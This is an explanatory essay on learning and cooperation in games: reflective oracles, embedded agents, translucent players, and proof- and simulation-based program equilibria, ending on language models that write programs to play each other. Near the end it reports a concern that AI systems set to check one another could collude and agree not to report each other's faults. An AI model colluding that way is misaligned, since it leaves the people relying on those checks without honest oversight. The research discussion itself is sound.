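John Nachbar proved in 1997, and more generally in 2005, that in many repeated games a rich prior can't contain the truth. He showed that three conditions conflict:

- Learning: each player learns to predict the other whenever the other uses a strategy she considers possible.
- Variety: if a player considers some strategy possible, she also considers simple variations on it, and the other player considers the corresponding strategies for her.
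- Consistency: each player's best response is among the strategies the other considers possible.

The game of matching pennies shows why. Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they don't.

1. Suppose Ann's best response to her beliefs is a strategy s that never randomises, and Ben considers s possible.
2. By variety, Ann considers it possible that Ben always shows the opposite of what s shows.
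3. By learning, she would come to predict this strategy if he used it, and would then match his coin.
4. But s never matches it, so s was not her best response.

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related obstacle for perfectly rational players who don't know each other's exact payoffs because chance adds a small amount to each payoff before a game like matching pennies begins. They showed that in some such games, the players can't all learn to predict one another even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

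For example, suppose Ann gets 1 + x for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, where x is a random number between 0 and 0.01 that only she knows. She cares only about the current round. If she thinks Ben will show heads with probability b, heads is worth b(1 + x) to her and tails is worth 1 − b, so she is indifferent only if b = 1/(2 + x). Her forecasts don't depend on x, and she has at most one for each possible history, so the chance that any of them equals this number is zero. Ann therefore never has a reason to randomise. A player who could predict the other would win every round.

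These results cast doubt on whether careful learning always leads to equilibrium, but they matter less for a player who doesn't need to predict anyone. A kicker who randomises in the right proportions secures his 78% chance of scoring without knowing anything about the keeper.

### Reflective oracles

Ann might try to predict Ben by simulating him, but if he is simulating her too, neither simulation finishes. No method can correctly predict every program's output, because a program could apply the method to itself and then do the opposite of what the method predicts.

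A reflective oracle, the imaginary device behind Kusum's predictor, avoids this by sometimes answering at random. One can ask it questions of this form: if program M runs on a given input, is the probability that it outputs 1 greater than p? M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
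- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, or choose at random.

Some programs never output anything. The oracle may assign the missing probability to the output 0 or the output 1, as long as it does so consistently.

Consider a program that asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite:

| Oracle's answer | Program's output | Probability of 1 | Do the rules allow the answer? |
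|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Always 0 | 0 | No |
| Always no | Always 1 | 1 | No |
| Yes half the time | 1 half the time | 1/2 | Yes |

Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that some set of answers obeys the rules for every question at once. Leike and colleagues then gave an algorithm that approximates such a set. The algorithm takes the first k questions and considers possible answers, with each probability of "yes" rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. For three questions, there are 9³ = 729 sets of answers to check. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and rejects any set of answers that breaks a rule. It then extends the remaining sets to more questions and higher precision, backtracking when it reaches a dead end. Its answers eventually settle on those of a reflective oracle, but there is no general way to tell when they have.

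### A set that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues used the oracle to solve the grain-of-truth problem. Their set contains every strategy that a program can carry out with the help of one fixed reflective oracle. This includes every strategy an ordinary computer could follow. It also includes the best responses of players who consider the whole set possible. For a choice between two moves, the argument goes like this:

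1. With the oracle's help, a program can average the predictions of all the strategies in the set, including those whose programs might never finish.
2. It can therefore work with the expected values V₁ and V₂ of the two moves, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. A second program outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2. This is above 1/2 exactly when the first move is better.
4. The player asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. She makes the first move if it answers yes and the second if it answers no.

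All of this uses only programs and the oracle, so the best response belongs to the set.

Suppose Ann and Ben play one round of matching pennies for a prize of 1, and Ben shows heads with probability b. Heads is worth b to Ann and tails is worth 1 − b, so the second program outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b. If b were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and Ann would show heads. Ben, asking the same kind of question about her, would then show tails, so b would be 0, a contradiction. If b were below 1/2, Ann would show tails and Ben would show heads, so b would be 1, again a contradiction. So b must be 1/2, and the same goes for Ann's probability of heads. The players randomise because the oracle's answers are random, although neither player had a reason to randomise.

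Nachbar's argument doesn't apply to the set because a program that queries the oracle about Ann's next move gets a separate random answer, which may differ from hers. No strategy in the set can therefore always do the opposite of what she does. Foster and Young's games are outside the theory because it covers only games that programs can compute, and almost every number in a continuous range is uncomputable.

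If players also have to learn the rules of the game, a grain of truth isn't enough, because a Bayesian who thinks an action might be disastrous may avoid it forever and never find out that it is safe. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to her confidence in it, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If all players do this, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

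This proof didn't fully settle Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which is about ordinary Bayesian players in a known game. In 2025, Wyeth, Leike, Taylor and colleagues filled the gap by proving that such players reach approximate equilibrium in known repeated games if their beliefs cover the oracle's set of strategies. They also used the oracle to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour, which lets it act well without planning far ahead.

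### Predicting oneself along with the world

That agent still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about everything else. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Their agents' hypotheses are "universes", each of which generates the agent's own actions as well as everything it observes. The agent predicts its next observation o, after history h and action a, like this:

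P(o | h, a) = Σ w(u | h, a) × P(o | h, a, u), added up over all universes u

Here w is the agent's confidence in each universe. An ordinary Bayesian's confidence at this point would depend only on h, but this agent's also depends on a, because its own action is evidence about which universe it lives in. If another agent in that universe resembles it, its action is also evidence of what the other will do.

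Players who reason like this need new kinds of equilibrium:

- In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, with its action treated as evidence. Those beliefs also give the right probabilities to everything that actually happens. They can be wrong about what would follow from actions the agent never takes.
- In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also agree on what would follow from those actions. They take this from a shared distribution q over possible universes, which reflects real connections between them, such as shared genes.

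Take a single prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which both players cooperate. Let b be the chance, according to q, that the other player cooperates if you defect. Defecting is worth 1 + 4b, as before, and cooperating is worth 3, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if b is at most 1/2. For exact copies, b is 0. If the other player's move stays fixed whatever you do, b is 1, and you should defect as usual. In a correlated equilibrium, by contrast, a driver who runs a red light doesn't expect the other drivers to run theirs.

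Meulemans and colleagues prove a counterpart of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem for repeated games in which every agent sees all the moves and knows its own payoffs. Each agent's beliefs must have a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself, and must give every possible history a nonzero probability. For any ε > 0, there is then a round after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium in which their beliefs are within ε of the truth. If they all start with the same beliefs, their play also comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. If an agent's beliefs about itself contain no information about the others, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's.

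### Learning that the other player is a copy

Meulemans and colleagues give an example of how such agents could come to cooperate. Two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but neither knows at first that the other is a copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent cares only about the current round, so neither can gain by building a reputation.

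Each agent starts with confidence α that the other is a copy of it, and gives the remaining 1 − α to the other having an unrelated policy. Let β be its current confidence that the other is a copy, and c the chance that an unrelated player cooperates this round. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2β + 2(1 − β)c, and defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 2(1 − β)c. The agent should therefore cooperate when β is above 1/2.

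At first β is too low, so both defect. But every round in which they make the same move is evidence that they are copies. If m is the chance that an unrelated player would have defected in every round so far, Bayes' rule gives

β = α / (α + (1 − α)m)

Suppose α is 10%. Also suppose that 1% of unrelated players would always defect against a defector, and that half of the others stop defecting after each round:

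| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Confidence in a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 50.5% | 18% | Defect |
| 2 | 25.8% | 30% | Defect |
| 3 | 13.4% | 45% | Defect |
| 4 | 7.2% | 61% | Cooperate |

They cooperate from the fifth round on, and their confidence keeps rising. But m never falls below 1%, so with α under about 1% they would have defected forever, which is also a subjective embedded equilibrium.

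By the same formula, similar behaviour is weak evidence of similarity when almost anyone would have done the same, because m is then close to 100% and β hardly changes. Two drivers who both stop at a red light learn very little about how alike they are. For people, a reasonable rule is to predict others by asking what you would do in their place, and to trust the answer more if they have already matched you in choices that most people would have made differently.

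An ordinary Bayesian would also cooperate if she thought that her move caused the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues show that in games where players have to learn how the world responds to them, subjective embedded equilibria are mathematically the same as the older subjective Nash equilibria. The embedded agent's advantage is that it can cooperate because it correctly believes that the other player is a copy of it.

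### Why simple worlds contain similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor supports a high α, because a world with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. Suppose an agent's program takes 100 bits, and specifying that the second agent is the same as the first takes 10 more. Two copies then take 110 bits, and two different agents of the same size take 200. Under the Solomonoff prior, where each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, the pair of copies is 2⁹⁰ times as likely as that particular pair of different agents.

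However, there are many other possible pairs, so the copies aren't 2⁹⁰ times as likely as all the others combined. In this example, α would be only about 1/1,024. For the agents to end up cooperating, α must exceed roughly the prior chance that an unrelated player always defects. "Always defect" is also a very short program. If it takes 6 bits, its weight is 1/64, which is more than α, and the copies defect forever. So whether they cooperate can depend on which of two short descriptions is shorter in the language used to describe worlds.

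The general theorem does not depend on the language. Meulemans and colleagues measure the connection between an agent and its environment by

S = log₂ [w(both together) / (w(agent) × w(environment))]

If an agent and an environment each have a prior probability of 1/100 and the pair has 1/1,000, the pair is ten times as likely as it would be if they were independent, so S is 3.3 bits. They prove that S can be arbitrarily large under any Solomonoff prior. The proof uses agents and environments that contain the same complicated subroutine, which a description of the pair needs to include only once.

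This is a good argument against assuming that an agent's own policy is no evidence about the world. It doesn't determine how much evidence your choice gives you about a particular person's choice. Meulemans and colleagues also show that taking such connections into account can't make predictions worse on average. But this average weights each world by the agent's own prior, so the result is reassuring only if the prior is sensible.

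### One oracle for everyone

No computer can run these ideal agents. They rely either on a reflective oracle or on a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about its own predictions. When a program never finishes, the inductor doesn't assign the missing probability arbitrarily. However, all agents that use it must start with the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that always look the same number of steps ahead can go on choosing badly forever, so the agents' planning has to get deeper and more accurate over time.

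All agents must also consult the same oracle, which amounts to what Meulemans and colleagues call "precomputed consistency". This assumption is stronger than it sounds, because a shared oracle provides a convention that real people have to establish for themselves. Suppose two people meet on a narrow path, and each can step to their own left or right. They pass safely if both expect left and step left, or if both expect right and step right. A shared oracle selects one of these patterns for both. With separate oracles, one person could expect left and the other right, and they would collide.

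Practical versions of these agents would probably lose the grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues don't know how much of the theory would still hold. They compare their agents to today's large AI models, which also learn to predict sequences of their own actions and observations. But those models learn from separate batches of past data, and it is an open question whether such training can produce good predictions of a world that changes as other agents learn.

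### Beliefs about untried actions

Even an ideal agent can hold false beliefs about actions it never tries. Suppose a clerk is sure that asking for a raise would get her fired. She never asks, so she never sees evidence against this belief. Not asking is her best policy given her beliefs, and her beliefs are right about everything that happens.

This problem is very general when players don't know how the world rewards their actions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in any environment, any set of policies that don't randomise is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. Knowing that agents have reached such an equilibrium therefore tells us almost nothing about how well they are doing. The convergence theorem is more informative in repeated games with known payoffs, but even there some subjective embedded equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium would produce.

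Treating one's own actions as evidence can make the trap worse. The clerk fears a bad response from her boss, but an embedded agent can also believe that merely wanting to do something unusual is a sign that it lives in a bad universe, as Emmy took going right as a sign that a cosmic ray had damaged her.

Thompson sampling would make an agent try such actions, but some of them really are disastrous. The usual guarantee is only that the agent eventually acts as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. An agent that has crippled itself meets this standard easily, because nothing it does makes any difference.

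### The reliance on evidential reasoning

Cooperation between copies in a single round depends on treating one's own choice as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues defend this by arguing that causal decision theory is right for an agent outside the system it acts on. They say an embedded agent's choice is part of how its universe unfolds, so ignoring what the choice reveals would make its predictions worse. But a causal theorist can accept all of these predictions and still defect, because making predictions more accurate doesn't settle which of them should guide her choice.

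The theory also doesn't distinguish between kinds of evidence. A universe can link an agent's actions to its surroundings in any way, so the agent could make the same mistake as the evidential theorist in the smoking lesion problem.

Meulemans and colleagues say their approach gets the benefits of functional decision theory without supposing that a fixed program gives a different output. Their agent is unsure which program it is running, so it can consider each action by asking which universes would contain it. But an agent whose beliefs have a grain of truth learns to predict itself. As it becomes certain that it will cooperate, its beliefs about what would happen if it defected come to depend on the tiny probabilities it still gives to defecting.

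For example, suppose an agent is almost certain that both players will cooperate. If it puts all the remaining probability on "we both defect", it expects a payoff of 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it instead puts that probability on "I defect and the other cooperates", it expects 5 from defecting, and cooperation is no longer the best choice. As long as both players cooperate, neither agent sees evidence of which belief is right.

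The shared distribution q in an embedded equilibrium removes this ambiguity, but someone other than the agents has to supply q. This is easy for exact copies. For two business partners, q would have to include the chance that one would cheat if the other did, which is what they most need to know.

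## Agents that can partly see one another's decisions

Business partners deciding whether to trust each other need to know how likely one is to cheat if the other does. Sometimes they can see signs of each other's plans. A person who plans to cheat may blush, a company's plans may leak, and a program's code may be public. Anyone considering cheating must then allow for the possibility that the other will notice in time to respond.

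### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that this gives self-interested people a reason to be trustworthy. He compared a "straightforward maximiser", who always makes the move that serves her best given what others do and so defects in a single prisoner's dilemma, with a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If nobody could tell the two apart, straightforward maximisers would do better. But Gauthier thought people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. He concluded that a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximiser, because others would be more likely to cooperate with her than with a straightforward maximiser.

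Whether this works depends on how well people judge. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in a population and p the chance that two of them recognise each other. Let q be the chance that one of them mistakenly trusts a straightforward maximiser. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average results are:

- Constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4rq

Mutual defection gives each agent a payoff of 1. A constrained maximiser gets 2 more than this when she and another constrained maximiser recognise each other, and 1 less when a straightforward maximiser cheats her. A straightforward maximiser gets 4 more when he cheats someone. Suppose two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other 60% of the time (p), and a straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained one cheats her 20% of the time (q). If half the population is constrained, constrained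 maximisers average 1.5 and straightforward maximisers average 1.4. If only a tenth is constrained, the averages are 0.94 and 1.08. Constrained maximisers therefore need to be better at telling the two types apart when they are rare if they are to do better than straightforward maximisers.

Gauthier's argument is about which disposition to have. One can accept it and still think that defecting is the right act in a single prisoner's dilemma, as MacAskill thinks it is for causal decision theorists.

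### A plan that might leak

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, apply the idea to the act itself. In their example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing gains a firm $1 million and costs its rival $20 million. Each firm has to discuss the decision with its board, and there is a 10% chance that a plan to sue leaks and the rival sues in return. Planning to sue therefore costs a firm $2 million on average (10% of $20 million), which is more than it gains, so neither firm sues. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

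In standard game theory, a player compares her moves while holding her beliefs about the other players fixed. Halpern and Pass let those beliefs depend on the move. Their "closest-state function" takes a state of the world and a move a player might switch to, and gives the state that would result, including everyone's reactions. A player is rational if she expects her intended move, given her current beliefs, to do at least as well as any other move would, given her beliefs about what would happen if she switched to it.

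Here is how this works in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann intends to cooperate and believes that Ben will cooperate with probability b. If she plans to defect instead, he will notice with probability a and defect too. Cooperating is worth 3b to her. If she defects, the chance that Ben cooperates falls to b(1 − a), so defecting is worth

5b(1 − a) + 1 − b(1 − a) = 1 + 4b(1 − a)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3b ≥ 1 + 4b(1 − a), which means

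a ≥ (1 + b) / (4b)

| Chance that Ben cooperates (b) | Chance of noticing that Ann needs (a) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 75% | 58% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 33% | 100% |

If b is below a third, cooperating is worth less to Ann than the 1 she can guarantee herself by defecting, however well Ben can see her decision.

A causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because Ann's plan causes Ben to change his move. The twin in a separate room sees nothing, so the argument gives a causal decision theorist no reason to cooperate with the twin.

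The theory doesn't specify a and b, and without them it provides little guidance. Halpern and Pass worked out what players might do if all of them are rational in this sense, believe that the others would stay rational even if they themselves switched moves, and so on. If switching can change beliefs in any way, players can rule out a move only when its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other move. They can then repeat this with the remaining moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best payoff from cooperating is 3 and the worst from defecting is 1, so the theory permits both moves.

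### Human behaviour in social dilemmas

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, used the theory to explain why people cooperate in experiments when standard theory predicts that they won't. They considered four games in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but the only Nash equilibrium is for all to defect:

| Game | What cooperating means | People cooperate more when |
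|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | paying a cost to give the other player a larger benefit | the benefit is larger or the cost is smaller |
| Public goods game | putting your whole dollar into a pool that grows and is then shared equally | each dollar returns more, or the group is larger |
| Traveler's dilemma | claiming the maximum for damaged luggage, although whoever claims less gets a bonus and whoever claims more pays a penalty | the bonus and penalty are smaller |
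| Bertrand competition | charging the highest price, although the cheapest firm makes all the sales | there are fewer firms, or the minimum price is lower |

Nash equilibrium predicts no cooperation in any of these cases, so it can't explain the patterns in the last column. Translucency predicts all of them. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating pays if

a × b × benefit ≥ cost

Suppose a woman thinks other players cooperate half the time and would notice 40% of the time if she planned to defect. If cooperating costs her $1, she should cooperate when doing so gives the other player at least $5.

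In a public goods game where each dollar in the pool returns 40 cents to every member, contributing a dollar costs a player 60 cents after her own share comes back. If she plans to keep her dollar, she expects each other member to become 20 percentage points less likely to contribute, which costs her 8 cents per member. She should therefore contribute if there are at least eight others. In Bertrand competition, a larger group makes cooperation harder, because a single firm that undercuts the rest takes all the sales. If a firm expects each rival to charge the top price half the time, and the minimum price is a tenth of the top one, charging the top price can't be its most profitable choice when there are more than four firms.

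The theory also fits a puzzling result from Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. In their experiments, 90% of people defected when they knew what the other player had chosen, but only 63% did when they didn't know. Someone who has already chosen can't react to your plans, so translucency gives you no reason to cooperate with them. (It doesn't explain the 10% who cooperated anyway.)

Random error is a worse explanation for cooperation. Defecting is always the better move for a selfish player who expects no reaction, so even one who makes mistakes would defect more than half the time. Yet close to 80% of people cooperated in one experiment where the benefit was ten times the cost.

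A theory by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin does as well as translucency in all four games. They assume that people care about themselves, the total payoff and whoever is worst off. Capraro and Halpern try to separate the two theories with a game in which you either take a sum of money from a stranger or give the stranger the same sum. About a sixth of people strictly preferred to give, which the Charness–Rabin theory doesn't allow. Translucency can explain this if these people think their friends might find out and would approve. But that explanation requires a further assumption about what the friends value, so the result is weak evidence for translucency.

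A more serious problem is that players in most of these experiments were anonymous and used computers, so nobody could see a plan to defect. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring to the laboratory beliefs they formed face to face. They cite research showing that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. If this is right, the cooperators misjudged their situation and lost money. The experiments are therefore evidence about why people cooperate, but not about whether they gain by it. Nobody had measured a directly, and Capraro and Halpern listed some untested predictions, such as that travelers will cooperate more when the gap between the largest and smallest allowed claims is wider.

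### Programs that read each other's code

The opposite extreme is full visibility. Suppose each player submits a program to play for her, and each program receives the other's code before it moves. A program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a pair of such programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can support cooperation by cooperating if the other program's code is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. If Ann and Ben both submit this program, each gets 3. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 1. But if Ben's copy contains one extra space, both programs defect.

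Visibility also doesn't remove the bad equilibrium in which both programs always defect. As Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, neither player can gain by changing only her own program.

### Cooperation by proof

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues described a more robust program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, however that program is written, and otherwise defects. FairBot had unlimited time to search for proofs, but Critch's version of Löb's theorem for limited reasoners, published in a journal in 2019, extends the result to programs that could actually run.

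Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the limited program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It looks through every text of up to k characters for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two DUPOCs seem to be stuck, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will. When Critch and colleagues described the case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect. In fact, both programs cooperate if k is large enough:

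1. Let S be the sentence "DUPOC cooperates with its copy".
2. If S has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC will find it and cooperate, so S will be true.
3. The programs' proof system can prove step 2 from DUPOC's code.
4. By the limited version of Löb's theorem, S therefore has a proof of at most k characters.
5. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

This is also a program equilibrium. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no rival can get more than 3.

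Löb's theorem stopped Emmy, the robot, from trusting her successor, but it is useful here because DUPOC's code guarantees that a proof of its cooperation would make it cooperate. *Comparing Payor & Löb* calls this kind of arrangement a cooperative handshake.

### Payor's lemma

The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to its own provability. James Payor found a simpler result that also leads to cooperation. Payor's lemma is that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable, where □x means "x is provable" and → means "if … then".

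Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls a group trustworthy if □x → x, which means that if it is provable that everyone will cooperate, everyone does. Suppose each member cooperates if she can prove that the group is trustworthy. Then the proof goes like this:

| Line | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. | An "if" sentence with a true conclusion is true. |
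| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy. | Line 1 turns any proof of x into a proof of □x → x. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates. | This is how we assumed the members decide. |
| 4 | □x → x | The group is trustworthy. | It follows from lines 2 and 3. |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | The group is provably trustworthy. | We have just proved line 4. |
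| 6 | x | The group cooperates. | It follows from lines 3 and 5. |

A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* explains the idea behind the lemma. You look at what your opponent is thinking, but assume that whenever they check whether you cooperate, they conclude that you do. This assumption keeps the two agents from checking on each other endlessly.

The lemma works for a group of any size, and people can understand its condition. A member joins in if she can see that everyone would carry out the plan once they were all sure that the others would too.

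But people are rarely that sure. Since Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilities, cooperation that relies on it may fail when agents are confident but not certain. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* suggests that Payor's lemma might still work. In May 2026, the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Payor's Lemma* still described this as only a possibility.

Critch and colleagues proved one result about programs that act at random. Each program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. Two copies of such a program both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, which is 80% when q is 90%. But the programs still need a proof about how likely their opponent is to cooperate.

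### Surprising failures

CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect, so it never takes advantage of a cooperator. Yet two CUPODs with a large k defect against each other. The reasoning is the same as for two DUPOCs. If "CUPOD defects against its copy" has a short enough proof, CUPOD will find it and defect, which makes the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

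Letting CUPOD search through longer proofs can therefore make it less cooperative. If it can only check proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof that the program defects is that short.

Critch and colleagues suspected that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but couldn't prove it. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved it, using the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. With our usual payoffs, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0.

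Another program, DIMCID, tries to protect itself by defecting if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues posed its game against an unconditional cooperator as an easy exercise, and gave the answer that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every program, given enough time:

1. If DIMCID can prove that it defects, it can also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because an "if" sentence with a false condition is true.
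2. It then defects.
3. So "DIMCID defects" is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

This does not depend on the opponent's behaviour. The five-and-ten agent made much the same mistake when it rejected an option because of an "if" sentence that was true only because the agent rejected that option.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, but some games remain unsettled. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. Unlike DUPOC, it can therefore exploit programs that always cooperate. Whether two time-limited PrudentBots cooperate depends on an open question about how long it takes to prove that another program's proof search will fail.

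Critch and colleagues draw advice for institutions from these results. Two companies might each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. They could inspect each other's rules, staff and culture, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would be circular but valid, because each company would cooperate on reading it. Two companies that cooperate only because neither has found proof of the other's bad intentions could turn against each other after the same kind of inspection. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt the first kind of policy before letting others inspect them. The advice is sensible, but the theorems support it only by analogy, because nobody can prove what a company will do.

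### Simulation instead of proof

A program can also predict its opponent's move by simulating it, but two programs that always simulate each other never finish. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that move. If ε is 5%, reaching that simulation takes 20 steps on average.

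An opponent that always defects gets 5 on the 5% of occasions when the program cooperates outright and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.2. That is far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. DUPOC, however, would avoid even the loss that the program takes on those 5% of occasions.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that his program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate, and that the pair is also an equilibrium. Two players therefore don't have to agree in advance on how to check each other. However, simulation doesn't extend easily to larger groups. In a three-player game, each program has to simulate two others. With ε at 5%, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations keeps growing, a problem that *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares to a hydra.

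Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computation than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues concede that searching for a proof by trying every text in alphabetical order is hopelessly slow, but reply that a program can try promising proofs first. If the right proof is at the top of both programs' lists, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch's *Acausal normalcy* adds that arguments about arguments don't cause the endless recursion that simulations of simulations do. Critch and colleagues' reply is convincing for programs written with each other in mind, but when a program faces an unfamiliar one, the right proof may not be at the top of its list.

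### Seeing part of a program

Most agents see only part of how others decide. Duclaux and colleagues model this with eight programs and a signal that gives each program some information about which of the eight it faces. Visibility runs from 0, where the signal reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. Each program also has a caution level. At 0.8, it cooperates only if it is at least 80% sure that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full visibility.

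In one set of simulations, all equilibria led to mutual defection at a caution of 0.8 and a visibility of 0.47. At a visibility of 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. At a caution of 0.5, a visibility of 0.14 was enough, while programs that required certainty needed full visibility.

The exact thresholds depend on the choice of eight programs and on an unproved assumption about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high visibility still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

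A more general theorem in the same paper applies when each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes whatever move she wants. If players don't randomise, the possible outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. Visibility helps only if it reveals what someone will do. For example, a test of good behaviour can't support cooperation if people can tell when they are taking it.

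### Language models that write the programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can play these games. In the first test, 12 models read the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when random text replaced all the names in the code. Today's models are considerably stronger than the ones tested.

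Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten matches, the programs played ten rounds and could read each other's code. Between matches, the agents could study their opponents' last programs and rewrite their own. Some agents were told only to maximise their score. Others were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group was told it could use deception.

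The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types, and they often wrote defences into their programs. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler over time and came to resemble tit for tat.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types of agent would spread if higher scorers became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on all cooperative or all deceptive agents, depending on where it started. The plain score-maximisers took over in a second game, where players move around a grid collecting coins and each player has a colour, losing 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of that colour.

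These results are encouraging about models' ability to read code, but they are weak evidence that visibility produces cooperation. Each match has ten rounds, so a program can respond to its opponent's earlier moves and has little need to read the opponent's code. A better test would use single-round games and compare agents that can see each other's code with agents that can't.

### When it pays to be readable

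This work supports letting others see how you decide and cooperating with those who you can see will cooperate with you. The first makes the second believable. If Ann becomes easier to read, a rises in her own calculation, so cooperating may become her best move, which gives Ben a better reason to trust her.

The rule is well supported for programs that can read each other completely, but for people it depends on how much others notice. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, even someone who is sure that a stranger will cooperate does better by defecting, unless there is at least a 50% chance that the stranger would notice the plan in time. Liars tend to overestimate how easily others see through them, so the real chance may often be lower than they think. The rule is better suited to colleagues who know each other well, or to organisations that can inspect each other's accounts.

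Being readable is harmful in several situations:

- Your cooperation has no conditions. Anyone who can see this can defect against you safely, as PrudentBot does against a program that always cooperates.
- You can't see the other side. A conditional cooperator needs evidence about her partner, and without it she has to guess while her partner doesn't.
- Your interests are directly opposed. The penalty kicker in the earlier example scores 78% of the time if he randomises well. If the keeper can read which way he will shoot, he can score at most 70%.
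- Your policy rewards threats. A blackmailer who can see that you would pay has a reason to threaten you.

Cooperation between players who can read each other may also harm everyone else. In Bertrand competition, firms cooperate by all charging the highest price, at their customers' expense. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems assigned to check one another's work may find it easier to agree not to report each other's faults if they can read each other. The people who rely on these checks may therefore want to limit what the systems can learn about one another.

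## Choosing among many possible agreements

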